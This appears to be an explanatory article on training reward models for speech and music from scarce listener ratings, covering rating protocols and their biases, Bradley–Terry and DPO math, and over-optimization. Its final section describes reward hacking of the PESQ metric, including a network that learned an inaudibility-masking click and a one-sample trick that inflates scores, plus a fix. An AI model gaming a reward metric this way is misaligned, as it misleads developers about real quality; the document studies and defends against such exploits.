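# Building trustworthy preference models where human ratings are scarce: lessons from audio and music evaluation

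## How listeners' judgements become a reward model

A preference model is a statistical model, trained on human judgements, that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. It gives each output a score, and the output with the higher score is the predicted favourite. When developers use the score to train another system, they call the model a reward model. Preference models are a standard part of training chatbots. Researchers have also built them for images and, more recently, for synthetic speech and generated music, where judges have to listen to the outputs.

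Sound is difficult to rate at scale because people have to listen to it. A generator in training needs a score for every output. A run that samples 500 ten-second clips at each of 2,000 training steps produces a million clips, or about 2,800 hours of sound, and a human panel would have to rate each batch before the next step could begin. No panel can do this, so developers collect a limited number of judgements, fit a model to them, and use the model's scores in place of further ratings.

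Reward models for sound have far less public preference data to learn from than those for text or images. The text reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) learned from 26 million preference pairs, curated by people and AI models together. For images, the HPDv3 collection holds 1.17 million annotated comparisons, according to *PosterReward* (2026), and its predecessor held 798,000, according to *HPSv3* (2025). *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the open music collections with human labels: the smallest has 500 rated clips, the largest has 15,600 comparisons, and the paper's own collection adds 4,027. The largest is about a seventy-fifth of the size of HPDv3. MusicRL gathered some 300,000 choices, but *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) notes that the data are private.

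Ma and colleagues argue against replacing listeners' judgements with streaming services' enormous records of what people play, because those records measure the wrong thing. A playlist shows that someone likes a genre or an artist, but not which of two generated clips is better made or which follows the instruction that produced it.

### Three ways of asking a listener

The simplest procedure is an absolute rating. A listener hears one clip and picks a point on a scale: 5 excellent, 4 good, 3 fair, 2 poor, 1 bad. The average over listeners is the mean opinion score, or MOS. The procedure comes from telephony, and the standard reference is ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), usually cited by its number, P.800. (ITU is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecoms standards.)

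Absolute rating takes little time because each listener hears each clip once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of clips. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation* (2011), a literature review from a US government laboratory, cites a study of mobile video in which the five-point scale took 12 seconds, a side-by-side method took 29, and a method that plays every pair twice took 41. The times would differ for audio, but the methods would probably rank in the same order. The review recommends at least 24 raters in a controlled room and 35 in a public place. It also describes an experiment in six laboratories across four countries, where results from any two laboratories correlated at 0.97 or above once each panel had 24 members.

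That repeatability is impressive, but all six laboratories played the same material, and scores change with the material. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) started from a large test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 speech systems together. It then reported four new tests on only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems, with new listeners and clips from the original set. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear, a habit researchers call range-equalizing bias. No clip from the top eleven systems received a 1 in the large test, but many did when listeners heard only those eleven. One system's score fell by 1.28 points although its recordings had not changed.

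Listeners kept some absolute sense of quality, since their ratings in the narrow tests still leaned towards the top of the scale. The narrow tests were also more sensitive. Among the top eleven systems, the large test separated two pairs with statistical significance, and the small one separated 25. Cooper and Yamagishi also note that published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech synthesizer, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The comparison is loose because the tests differed in many ways, but the fall probably doesn't mean that the synthesizer got worse.

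Absolute rating assumes that listeners share a scale and that the scale stays the same from one test to the next. When these assumptions fail, the problem is a nuisance in a single test but worse in training a preference model. A training set pooled from several studies will contain a 3 from one study that means the same as a 4 from another, and nothing in the audio shows which ratings are equivalent.

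A comparison does not require that assumption. The listener hears two clips and judges one against the other. P.800 includes a graded version with seven points, from "much better" (+3) through "about the same" (0) to "much worse" (−3). Speech researchers call the average a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS). *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for speech synthesis, recommends CMOS for fine distinctions, when absolute scores bunch near the top. In the ungraded version, the listener only says which clip they prefer.

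A pairwise comparison can force listeners to choose or let them answer "no preference". *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study of software that cleans up noisy speech, allowed that answer when it asked listeners which recording they would prefer for everyday listening. Suppose 100 people compare clips A and B. If 80 have no preference and the other 20 split evenly, the average preference is zero. The average is also zero if 50 choose A and 50 choose B, even though every listener now has a preference, rather than only 20% of them. The "no preference" option separates clips that sound alike from clips that divide listeners, which a forced choice could not do.

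Music researchers disagree about how to handle ties. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, count a tie as half a vote for each side. Ma and colleagues discard ties, reasoning that people differ in how large a difference they need to name a winner. Discarding votes is a problem when data are scarce. Ma and colleagues kept 1,340 of 2,800 logged votes from a public music-comparison site after removing ties, "both bad" votes and failed generations.

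*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) directly tested whether comparisons give cleaner data than absolute scores, though on paintings. Experts judged pictures both ways under matched conditions, and agreed with one another more when comparing pairs. The gain was largest for overall quality and smallest for colouring. This fits the idea that comparison helps most when the question is vague, and whether a piece of music is good is a very vague question.

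It matters whether listeners compared the clips themselves. Shi, Ai and Ling (2025), in *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment*, had little preference data for speech, so they built pairs from existing absolute ratings and counted the clip with the higher mean opinion score (MOS) as the winner. This is sensible when data are scarce, but the pairs inherit any noise in the ratings. Fan and Williamson (2026), in *PrefSQA*, trained a speech-quality model on several kinds of pair and found only small improvements on pairs derived from MOS, but clear ones on other sets.

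Comparing every pair of N systems takes N(N − 1)/2 pairings, so 10 systems need 45. The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, a contest for software that re-sings a recording in another voice or style, evaluated 33 systems in 2025. Comparing every pair of them would take 528 pairings, each needing several songs and several listeners. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated ways of choosing fewer pairs. Their own method, which pairs clips whose current scores are close, recovered the true ranking fastest. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than pairing clips at random. The listeners were also simulated, with judgement errors at a fixed rate, so these results still need to be tested with people.

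Comparing audio is difficult because a listener cannot hear two clips at once. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preference ratings for speech and text, warns that either-or choices in audio are prone to recency bias, a pull towards whichever clip came last, and recommends a continuous scale instead. Moderately reliable labels required three or four raters per item. Listeners may also judge qualities other than the one they were asked to compare. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when listeners compared samples for singing style, other qualities, such as the singer's identity, could affect their choice.

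The remaining procedure is MUSHRA, defined in ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners compare several versions of the same sound on one screen, next to a known original, and rate each from 0 to 100. This combines ratings with direct comparison. About 20 listeners are often enough, but ITU wants them experienced and trained, and recommends no more than 12 signals in a trial. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) recommends MUSHRA for compression and repair, where there is an original recording to be faithful to. For outputs with no original, such as a song generated from text, it recommends preference tests.

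### From choices to a score

A pile of choices is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives every item a number s and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two numbers:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half. If clip A scores 0.8 and clip B scores 0.3, the difference is 0.5 and A should win about 62% of the time. A third clip at −0.2 should lose to A about 73% of the time. The model predicts this even if nobody compared those two clips, so listeners don't have to compare every pair.

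In its original use the model has one free number per item. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of speech synthesis in Indian languages, uses it that way to rank systems: the study refits the model on 500 random resamples of the votes, and places one system above another only if its whole confidence interval lies higher. A table of this kind has no entry for a clip that arrives tomorrow. A reward model replaces the table with a neural network that computes s from the sound itself, often with the text prompt as a further input. Both clips of a pair go through the same network, and training minimizes the loss

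−log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

over all the recorded choices. In the example, a listener who picks A adds 0.47 to the loss, and a listener who picks B adds 0.97. The push on the scores follows the surprise. Each vote for A widens the gap with a force of 0.38, and each vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.62. If 62 listeners in 100 choose A, the two pushes cancel and the gap stays at 0.5. So the network does not need unanimous listeners, and a steady split among them is information it can use.

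Two properties of the model cause problems later. First, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no meaning, and a clip with a high score may only be better than other poor clips. Second, the model has a single scale for everyone. If a tie counts as half a vote, the indifferent and divided groups of 100 listeners described earlier both give a probability of one half and a score gap of zero. Kim and colleagues regard the population-level probability as the proper way to give a subjective signal a well-defined score, and it may be for a product with one setting for all users. But a reward model with a single scale can give a middling score to a piece of music that half its audience loves.

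### Putting the score to work

The least invasive use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which requires no retraining. The generator produces N outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This takes N generations for each output delivered, and it can only find what the generator could already produce. A top score that rises with N is not evidence of success, because the expected maximum of a larger sample cannot be lower, whatever the score measures.

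Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Left alone, this process would chase the score anywhere, so the usual objective includes a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new generator's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if the generator has not changed. The number β sets how heavily divergence is penalised. In the ideal solution, each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Two clips that were equally probable, with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, end up at odds of 1.65 to 1 if β is 1, and 148 to 1 if β is 0.1. At the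 lower β, a half-point difference that stood for a 62% preference among listeners nearly eliminates the lower-scoring clip. Herremans and Roy list the practical drawbacks as unstable training, heavy computation, and a generator that may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. It runs the ideal solution backwards. If the best generator multiplies each probability by e^(score/β), then the score must equal β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a constant that is the same for every output to that prompt. In a comparison the constant cancels. One can therefore put the generator's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train directly on pairs:

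−log σ(β log [p_new(winner)/p_old(winner)] − β log [p_new(loser)/p_old(loser)])

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred clip and halved that of the other. The expression inside σ is then 0.69, so the generator in effect predicts that listeners will choose the preferred clip two times in three. Many music generators are diffusion models, which build a sound by removing noise in steps and cannot compute the probability of a finished clip. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain how DPO can instead compare how well the model removes noise from the two clips. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it depends at least as much on the judgements. They train the generator directly, so there is no intermediate score to inspect.

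### Four tests of trust

Each of these methods will raise the score, or fit the preference pairs, whether or not people like the result. A reward model is trustworthy to the extent that it agrees with the right listeners, stays valid on new systems, reports calibrated confidence, and remains accurate when a system is optimized against it.

Papers nearly always report the model's agreement with listeners, commonly as pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the clip that the listener picked. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement among listeners keeps the attainable maximum below 100%. Deciding which listeners the model should agree with is harder. ITU warns that a MUSHRA result holds, in principle, only for the group of experienced listeners who took part, and a model fitted to their ratings can hardly hold more widely. Agreement also depends on whether scores are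 compared by system or by clip. A model may rank whole systems well by averaging over many clips and still be poor at choosing between two clips from one system, which is the only skill that best-of-N selection needs. Human panels show the same gap. In Cooper and Yamagishi's test of 93 systems, the ratings for the top eleven correlated with the original ratings at 0.85 when averaged by system, but at only 0.53 clip by clip.

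A reward model becomes less valid as new systems appear, because generators change faster than anyone can collect ratings. Kim and colleagues note that a new music system can have its own timbre and mixing, which can lead an older reward model to rate all of that system's output too high or too low. In speech, Cooper and Yamagishi report that the entrants in a contest for MOS prediction all found poor systems easy to score and middling and good ones harder, which is unfortunate because development happens on the good ones. A fair check leaves entire systems out of the training data, since holding back a few clips from familiar systems barely tests how the model handles new ones.

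When a calibrated model gives one clip in a pair a 62% chance of being preferred, listeners choose that clip about 62% of the time across all such pairs. Accuracy cannot detect poor calibration, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the predicted winners unchanged but turns the 62% into 99%. A developer who keeps only "confident" labels would then keep nearly everything. The damage is more direct in reinforcement learning, where multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on the ideal solution as dividing β by ten, so the generator moves much further from its starting point than the listeners' choices justify.

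Survival under optimization is the hardest test to pass because of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, both bell-shaped and equally spread. If you pick the highest-scoring clip out of many, on average half of its lead over the average clip is error, because error can raise a score as easily as quality can. Quality still rises, but only half as fast as the score. The problem gets worse when training moves the generator towards sounds unlike any the raters heard. The model's errors there are no longer random, and the generator can learn to repeat one. The score then keeps rising while listeners' approval stalls or falls, which is called over-optimization.

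High accuracy on ordinary clips cannot rule this out, because the clips that matter do not exist until someone has optimized against the score. The score itself cannot rule it out either. Modrzejewski and colleagues argue that a judge used as a training reward cannot provide independent evidence of improvement, and they ask developers who train on one to run a separate human comparison on the same items. That means going back to listeners after training, which takes hours that the reward model was meant to save.

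## The MUSHRA test and speech as good as the reference

Broadcast engineers designed MUSHRA to judge compressed audio, and speech researchers later adopted it to compare synthetic voices. Because a compressed recording can at best match the original, MUSHRA gives listeners no proper way to report when a synthetic voice sounds better than the human recording beside it. A reward model trained on their ratings will learn that the human recording is always best.

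### A trial, step by step

The listener has a slider and a play button for each version of a clip about ten seconds long. Another button, labelled as the reference, plays the original recording. Under the ITU's rules, a test of eight systems has eleven unlabelled versions: the eight outputs, a hidden copy of the reference, and two anchors. The anchors are copies of the original with the high frequencies removed, one above 3.5 kHz and the other above 7 kHz. The 3.5 kHz anchor sounds roughly like an old telephone line. The anchors give every listener the same poor and middling examples to judge the other versions against.

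Listeners can switch between versions as often as they like, and they rate each one with a slider from 0 to 100. The scale has five equal bands, from "bad" at the bottom to "excellent" above 80. ITU observes that listeners tend to start with a rough estimate, then rank the versions, then settle on numbers. Before the test, they must complete a training session in which they hear the full range of faults they will meet.

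Listeners rate "basic audio quality", which the ITU defines to include "any and all detected differences" from the reference. Under the sample instructions, they must give at least one version 100, because the reference is hidden among the versions. Afterwards the organisers drop any listener who rated the hidden reference below 90 in more than 15% of items, which allows three such ratings in a 20-item test. They also drop listeners who too often rated the 7 kHz anchor above 90.

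This makes sense for a codec, the software that shrinks a recording for storage or transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. A perfect codec returns exactly what went in, so the reference is the best possible output and every audible difference is a fault. A listener who marks down the hidden reference has failed to recognise it or has stopped paying attention. The ITU also limits the method to systems with plainly audible faults. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and if most are above 80, the results may be invalid.

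### A human recording as the standard

A sentence can be read aloud in many acceptable ways, and the human recording is only one of them, so a speech synthesizer has no single original to reproduce. Varadhan and colleagues studied the effects of using that recording as the reference in MUSHRA tests. They had 492 listeners rate three speech systems in Hindi and Tamil, and released the 246,000 ratings as a dataset named MANGO.

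In Hindi, the human recordings averaged 84.2 on the MUSHRA test and the best system averaged 67.7. But in a CMOS test, where listeners compared the two without knowing which was human, the difference was only 0.10, a tenth of the step from "about the same" to "slightly better". In Tamil, the synthesizer StyleTTS2 scored 71.4 on MUSHRA against 85.2 for the human recordings, yet listeners rated it slightly higher than them in the CMOS test.

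Varadhan and colleagues attribute the Hindi and Tamil results to reference-matching bias. Once listeners know which clip is the reference, they score the others by how closely they resemble it. A synthetic voice that pauses in a different place or stresses a different word loses points, even if its reading is just as good. Another possible explanation is that MUSHRA picks up differences that a quick comparison misses. That could explain part of the Hindi result. It explains the Tamil result less easily, because a more sensitive test should not reverse the order, although the reversal was small enough to count as a near tie.

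The Hindi anchor also outscored all three systems, although an anchor is supposed to mark the low end of the scale. It may have scored well because it resembled the reference. An anchor made to the ITU's specification is the human recording with the treble removed, so it keeps the speaker, timing and intonation, all of which a synthesizer may change. Listeners may also just have disliked muffled sound less than synthetic speech.

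ITU's screening rule, which excludes listeners who rate the hidden reference below 90 in more than 15% of items, would make the bias worse. It would exclude a listener who honestly prefers the synthetic voice and rates the human recording at 85 in a fifth of the items. The Hindi average of 84.2 for the reference probably includes many listeners whom the rule would have excluded. If every listener had only just passed, rating the reference at exactly 90 in 85% of items, the remaining ratings would have to average about 51 to produce that score. Strict screening would have raised the reference's score by removing the listeners most likely to disagree with the test's premise that the reference is best.

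A test's instructions can introduce the same premise. *Ready to Speak* (2026) adapts MUSHRA to judge how well text answers work when a synthetic voice reads them aloud. Its welcome page tells raters that the hidden reference is the best answer and that they should "rate it near 100". A high score for that answer mostly shows that raters followed the instructions. A rater who followed them but thought another answer sounded better could score it only slightly higher.

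### Removing the label and adding a scoresheet

Varadhan and colleagues tried two revised tests. One keeps the human recording among the clips but does not tell listeners that it is the reference. It still uses the sliders, so it comes close to isolating the effect of the label. Synthetic clips that surpassed the human recording received fairer scores in this test, which supports the bias explanation over the idea that MUSHRA is simply more sensitive. Strictly speaking, the revised test is no longer MUSHRA. The ITU complains that people often misuse the name for tests without a reference and anchors.

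The other change addresses judgement ambiguity. MUSHRA raters give each clip a single score and decide for themselves what goes into it. If one clip mispronounces a word and another is flat but accurate, two careful listeners can rank them in opposite orders because they weigh the faults differently. Varadhan and colleagues gave raters a detailed scoresheet with guidelines, and the variance between raters fell. Combining the scoresheet with the unnamed reference made ratings more reliable and more fine-grained.

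Lower variance is useful when ratings are scarce, because if variance halves, half as many raters give an equally precise average. But a scoresheet can also lower variance by directing raters to the same features, even if they would still disagree about which voice they prefer. A scoresheet that counts mispronunciations but leaves out warmth would produce consistent ratings even for a voice that people wouldn't want to listen to for long. Low variance therefore doesn't show that the ratings match listeners' preferences, so the scoresheet also needs to be checked against blind comparisons.

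Without a named reference, the organisers also can't identify careless listeners by their low ratings of the human recording, since those ratings may be sincere. They can use obviously bad clips instead, which doesn't require assuming which of the good clips is best. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, added two clips with the pitch flattened to a monotone and kept only listeners who rated each of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

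### Faults that come with any rating scale

A plain MOS test has no reference to match, but it has other faults, several of which MUSHRA shares. The best documented is range-equalizing bias, listeners' tendency to use the whole scale regardless of the clips' quality, which Cooper and Yamagishi measured. They also describe how researchers re-tested three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech-synthesis contest, alongside four modern ones. The old systems' scores fell by a full point. Their order stayed the same, but the difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant.

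Anchors are meant to prevent this but only partly succeed. Cooper and Yamagishi cite MUSHRA experiments in which scores moved with the mix of good and poor clips even though the anchors stayed the same. Balyka and Zielinski (2025) gave more than 120 untrained listeners MUSHRA tests in which the clips' quality levels were heavily skewed, on scales with and without printed labels. The skew distorted the scale more than the labels did. Zielinski (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, had already concluded that all such methods are inherently relative and that researchers should not use the scores to label quality as, say, "good". On that advice, researchers should not call the Hindi human recordings "excellent" and the best system "good", although their scores of 84.2 and 67.7 fall in those bands.

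MOS scores bunch together at the top of the scale. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate synthetic speech, warns that this saturation hides differences between strong systems. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) found that listeners using a five-point scale could not separate any of four high-quality codecs from its nearest neighbour. They also note that "bad" and "excellent" each cover a wider range of perceived quality than the labels between them, so a one-point step doesn't represent the same change in quality across the scale. A model trained to minimise the average error in points treats all the steps as equal.

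The wording of the question can matter as much as the scale. Onda and colleagues collected 15,360 ratings from 320 listeners, half native speakers of English and half of Japanese. The speakers they rated were four Americans and 20 Japanese learners of English. Each listener answered one of four questions: how natural the speech sounded, how human-like, how natural as native speech, or how natural as non-native speech. The table gives average ratings for the recordings that were processed only to remove noise, so every voice in it is a real person's.

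| Listeners | Question | American speakers | Japanese speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Natural | 4.28 | 2.75 | 1.53 |
| English | Human-like | 3.95 | 2.89 | 1.06 |
| English | Natural as native speech | 3.96 | 2.51 | 1.45 |
| English | Natural as non-native speech | 3.96 | 2.91 | 1.05 |
| Japanese | Natural | 4.23 | 3.33 | 0.90 |
| Japanese | Human-like | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| Japanese | Natural as native speech | 4.18 | 2.78 | 1.40 |
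| Japanese | Natural as non-native speech | 3.54 | 3.10 | 0.44 |

The question about human-likeness separated the processing systems most clearly. Among Japanese listeners, it also produced a gap between the two groups of speakers that was a quarter the size of the gap under another question. Accent still affected the ratings, because English listeners rated real Japanese speakers more than a point lower on human-likeness.

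Old ratings are hard to pool because it is usually impossible to find out which question the listeners answered. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022. Most did not report the scale labels, the size of the steps or the instructions, and it was often unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. Panels have also often been too small. *Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter) found that more than 60% of the speech-synthesis papers at a 2014 conference used fewer than 20 listeners. In the contest data it analysed, the significance of MOS differences became stable only with more than 30 listeners.

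Even the recruitment website affects listeners' scores. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) compared listeners from Prolific and MTurk. Both groups ranked codecs in the same order as experts, but only the Prolific listeners gave scores close to the experts', while the MTurk listeners' scores were bunched near the top of the scale. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) sensibly concludes that a MOS value is not meaningful on its own and cannot be compared with values from other papers.

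### How a protocol becomes a taste

Most of these faults do limited harm in a single well-run test, because they bias all the systems' scores similarly and the ranking stays the same. A reward model is more vulnerable to them, because it learns whatever patterns are in the ratings and uses them to judge new clips.

Suppose a listener's MUSHRA score equals the quality they would report in a blind test, minus half the audible distance from the reference. The human recording has a quality of 85 and a distance of zero, so it scores 85. A synthetic clip with a quality of 88 and a distance of 40 scores 68. The listener prefers the synthetic clip but rates it 17 points lower. If a developer optimizes a generator against these scores, a change that improves quality by 4 points but moves the voice 10 points further from the reference lowers the score by 1, and training will discard it. The real penalty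 won't be this simple. A reward model that isn't given the reference can only learn the penalty indirectly, as a preference for the speaking style and recording conditions that the human clips happened to share.

More ratings do not fix this. Random disagreement cancels out as the panel grows, but a bias caused by the instructions affects everyone who reads them, so it will be present in 246,000 ratings just as it is in 2,000. The usual accuracy check will not reveal it either. If the held-out ratings come from the same test, they have the same bias, and the model's measured accuracy improves as it learns that bias.

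Converting the ratings into preference pairs, as Shi, Ai and Ling did, doesn't help either. Pairs based on the Tamil averages would favor the human recordings over StyleTTS2, even though listeners slightly preferred StyleTTS2 in blind comparisons. A developer could catch this error with a modest number of blind comparisons that include human recordings. If the reward model scores the human recordings much higher where listeners are nearly tied, it has learned something other than their preference.

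Range-equalizing bias damages training data in another way. Researchers have trained several MOS predictors on the large test that Cooper and Yamagishi started from. That test could barely separate its top eleven systems, five of which were recordings of people, so its ratings contain almost no information about what makes one very good voice better than another. A model trained on them has little chance of learning the difference. Cooper and Yamagishi expect such predictors to be weak at ranking systems of similar quality, which is what developers of modern synthesizers need them to do.

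Something similar may already be happening with accents. Onda and colleagues found that UTMOS, a widely used model that predicts MOS from the audio alone, gave real Japanese speakers lower scores the stronger their accents were. Cleaning the recordings raised the rank correlation between a speaker's proficiency and their UTMOS score from 0.42 to 0.55, so noise was not the cause. Human listeners asked about "naturalness" showed much the same tendency, with correlations averaging about 0.52. UTMOS may therefore be predicting people's answers correctly, in which case the problem is the question they were asked. But another predictor, SSL-MOS, ranked the less proficient speakers higher, so not every model shows this pattern. Onda and colleagues point out that developers already use such predictors to filter training data and as reward models. A generator trained that way could drift towards native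 accents without anyone asking for it.

### Where the reference should stay

References are still useful when the goal is to match the original, as it is for codecs and for software that removes noise from a call. Codecs now use generative networks, which can rebuild badly damaged speech by inventing plausible detail. Lechler and Balić warn that the result may be clean, human-sounding speech in a slightly different voice, or with a wrong sound in a word. If a codec turns "fifteen" into "fifty", a listener who hears only the output has no reason to lower its score, but the mistake is obvious to a listener who can also play the original. A reward model for these systems should therefore learn to value matching the reference.

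Lechler and Balić's variant, MUSHRA-1S, keeps the reference but removes the competing systems. Listeners rate one system at a time against a fixed reference and a fixed anchor, so the other systems in the study cannot shift its score. On four similar codecs, its averages came within 0.53 points of a standard MUSHRA test. It also detected a difference between two of the codecs that a five-point scale missed. But the choice of anchor affected the ranking. With a poor anchor, the codec Stablecodec scored below another, ESC, in MUSHRA-1S but not in the standard test. With a better anchor, both tests put Stablecodec above ESC. Lechler and Balić treat standard MUSHRA as the ground truth, so by that standard MUSHRA-1S ranked the two codecs incorrectly with the poor anchor, and they could not fully explain why.

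They suggest adding such scores to the training data for MOS predictors, so that the predictors extend into the high-quality range where ordinary ratings saturate. This is a good idea for codecs, but for synthesizers it would bring back the penalty for differing from one particular recording, unless developers keep the two kinds of rating separate.

*Kanade* (2026), which presents a system for encoding speech, varies the protocol by task. Listeners hear the original recording as a reference when they judge how well the system has reconstructed it, and they hear the target speaker when they judge whether a converted voice matches. They get no reference for speech generated from text. The human recording is one of the unlabelled clips they rate, so it can score below the generated speech.

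## PESQ as a training target in speech enhancement

Speech enhancement is the removal of noise, echo and other damage from recorded speech. In the laboratory, researchers add noise to a clean recording and have the software undo the damage. As with a codec, they can then compute how close the result is to the original without asking any listeners. The standard measure is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a formula engineers wrote by hand to predict the MOS listeners would give. Some developers also train their software to raise its PESQ score, so the field has evidence of what happens when a proxy that tracks listeners' ratings fairly well becomes a training target.

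### What PESQ computes

PESQ compares a clean recording with a processed one. It first brings both to the same level, filters them to imitate a telephone handset, and aligns them in time. Level and timing have to match because a telephone network can change the volume or delay the signal without making the speech sound worse. PESQ then applies an auditory transform, which cuts each recording into short overlapping frames, measures the energy at each frequency, and estimates how loud each part would sound to a person. The difference between the two loudness patterns is called the disturbance. PESQ adds up the disturbance over frequency and time and maps the total to the MOS scale, where less disturbance means a higher score.

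ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) standardized this procedure for telephone networks and speech codecs. The original version assumes a handset that cuts off most sound below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz. An extension described by ITU (2007) covers 50 to 7,000 Hz, for listeners with headphones. The extension's scores were 0.8 points too low on average because the signals reached the loudness calculation at the wrong level. ITU issued a correction in 2018, but Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found in *Navigating PESQ* that every openly available implementation had left it out, and they released one that includes it.

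By then PESQ had an official successor, POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis), which replaced it in 2011 and works in a similar way, with improvements for modern networks. The scope of ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality assessment* (2014) explicitly includes telephone systems that use speech enhancement. ITU deleted the PESQ standards in January 2024. For that year, a Google Scholar search by Torcoli and colleagues returned over 4,600 results for PESQ and just over 100 for POLQA. They attribute PESQ's popularity mainly to its free code.

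PESQ is a decent measure. In two listening tests of software that makes dialogue clearer, Torcoli and colleagues found that PESQ's correlation with listeners' scores was between 0.73 and 0.85. In a third test, which included a system optimized on PESQ, the correlation was 0.28. The third test also used different material, so it proves little by itself, but Goodhart's law predicts such a drop.

### A network trained on PESQ alone

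de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, tested the law directly. They trained the same network, with about 30 million parameters, on the same noisy speech, and changed only the loss, the quantity that training reduces. One version minimized the squared difference between its output and the clean recording, sample by sample. Another, the "PESQetarian", simply maximized PESQ. Training needs a formula whose slope can be computed at every point, which PESQ does not have, so they used a smoothed copy called torch-pesq that skips the time alignment.

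The table gives average scores on a standard test set. Higher is better in every column except the last.

| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | DNSMOS | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

SI-SDR (scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio) rescales the clean recording to fit the output as closely as possible, then divides the power of that copy by the power of everything left over. It doesn't model hearing. A score of 18.8 decibels means the speech has about 76 times the power of the distortion, while −19.8 means the distortion has about 95 times the power of the speech. DNSMOS, which *DNSMOS* (2020) introduced for ranking noise suppressors, is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings from the processed recording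 alone. POLQA needs about three seconds of active speech and could score only just over half of the files.

The PESQ-trained network achieved a PESQ score of 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art on this test set. On every other measure in the table, its output was worse than the unprocessed noisy input. A speech recognizer made only slightly more errors on the output than on the noisy input, which suggests the words were mostly preserved, but the network had added high-pitched artefacts.

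Ten audio experts then rated ten clips from 0 to 100. They heard the enhanced versions, the noisy original and the clean recording in random order, without labels. They rated the PESQetarian worst, below even the noisy original, and the squared-error network best of the three networks they heard. The test was small, but its results agree in direction with POLQA, DNSMOS and SI-SDR.

### The click

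De Oliveira and colleagues trained the third network in the listening test to search for loopholes in PESQ. Its loss rewarded a high PESQ score and a low SI-SDR, so it had to distort the speech as much as possible while keeping the PESQ score high. The network learned to put a click at the start of each recording, so loud that the rest was inaudible by comparison. The experts could judge its output only after the researchers had cut off the first half-second and filtered out the lowest frequencies.

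To find out whether the click alone was enough, the researchers tested it without the network. They replaced the first sample of each noisy file with the number 666 and left the rest of the file, including the noise, unchanged. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard for this test set in June 2024.

Two steps in the calculation make this possible. The first is level alignment, which estimates how loud a recording is from the sum of its squared samples. Suppose a three-second clip has 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05, on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Their squares add up to 120. A single sample of 666 adds 443,556 to that sum, which, ignoring the filters, makes the clip appear about 61 times louder than it is. The level correction is then badly wrong, and PESQ severely underestimates the disturbance.

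PESQ does not penalise the click itself, which would otherwise count as an enormous disturbance. Before analysing a frame, PESQ multiplies it by a window, a curve that fades the frame in from zero and out again. The click is the first sample of the recording, where the window is exactly zero, so it is removed from the comparison after it has already distorted the level estimate. The trick ignores ITU's guidance, which recommends at least half a second of silence at both ends of a recording.

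The researchers also found a fix, which replaces the sum of squares with the 85th percentile of the squared samples multiplied by the number of samples. A single click cannot change that percentile. The fixed version of torch-pesq is practically immune to the trick and still correlates at 0.973 with ordinary PESQ scores on the test set.

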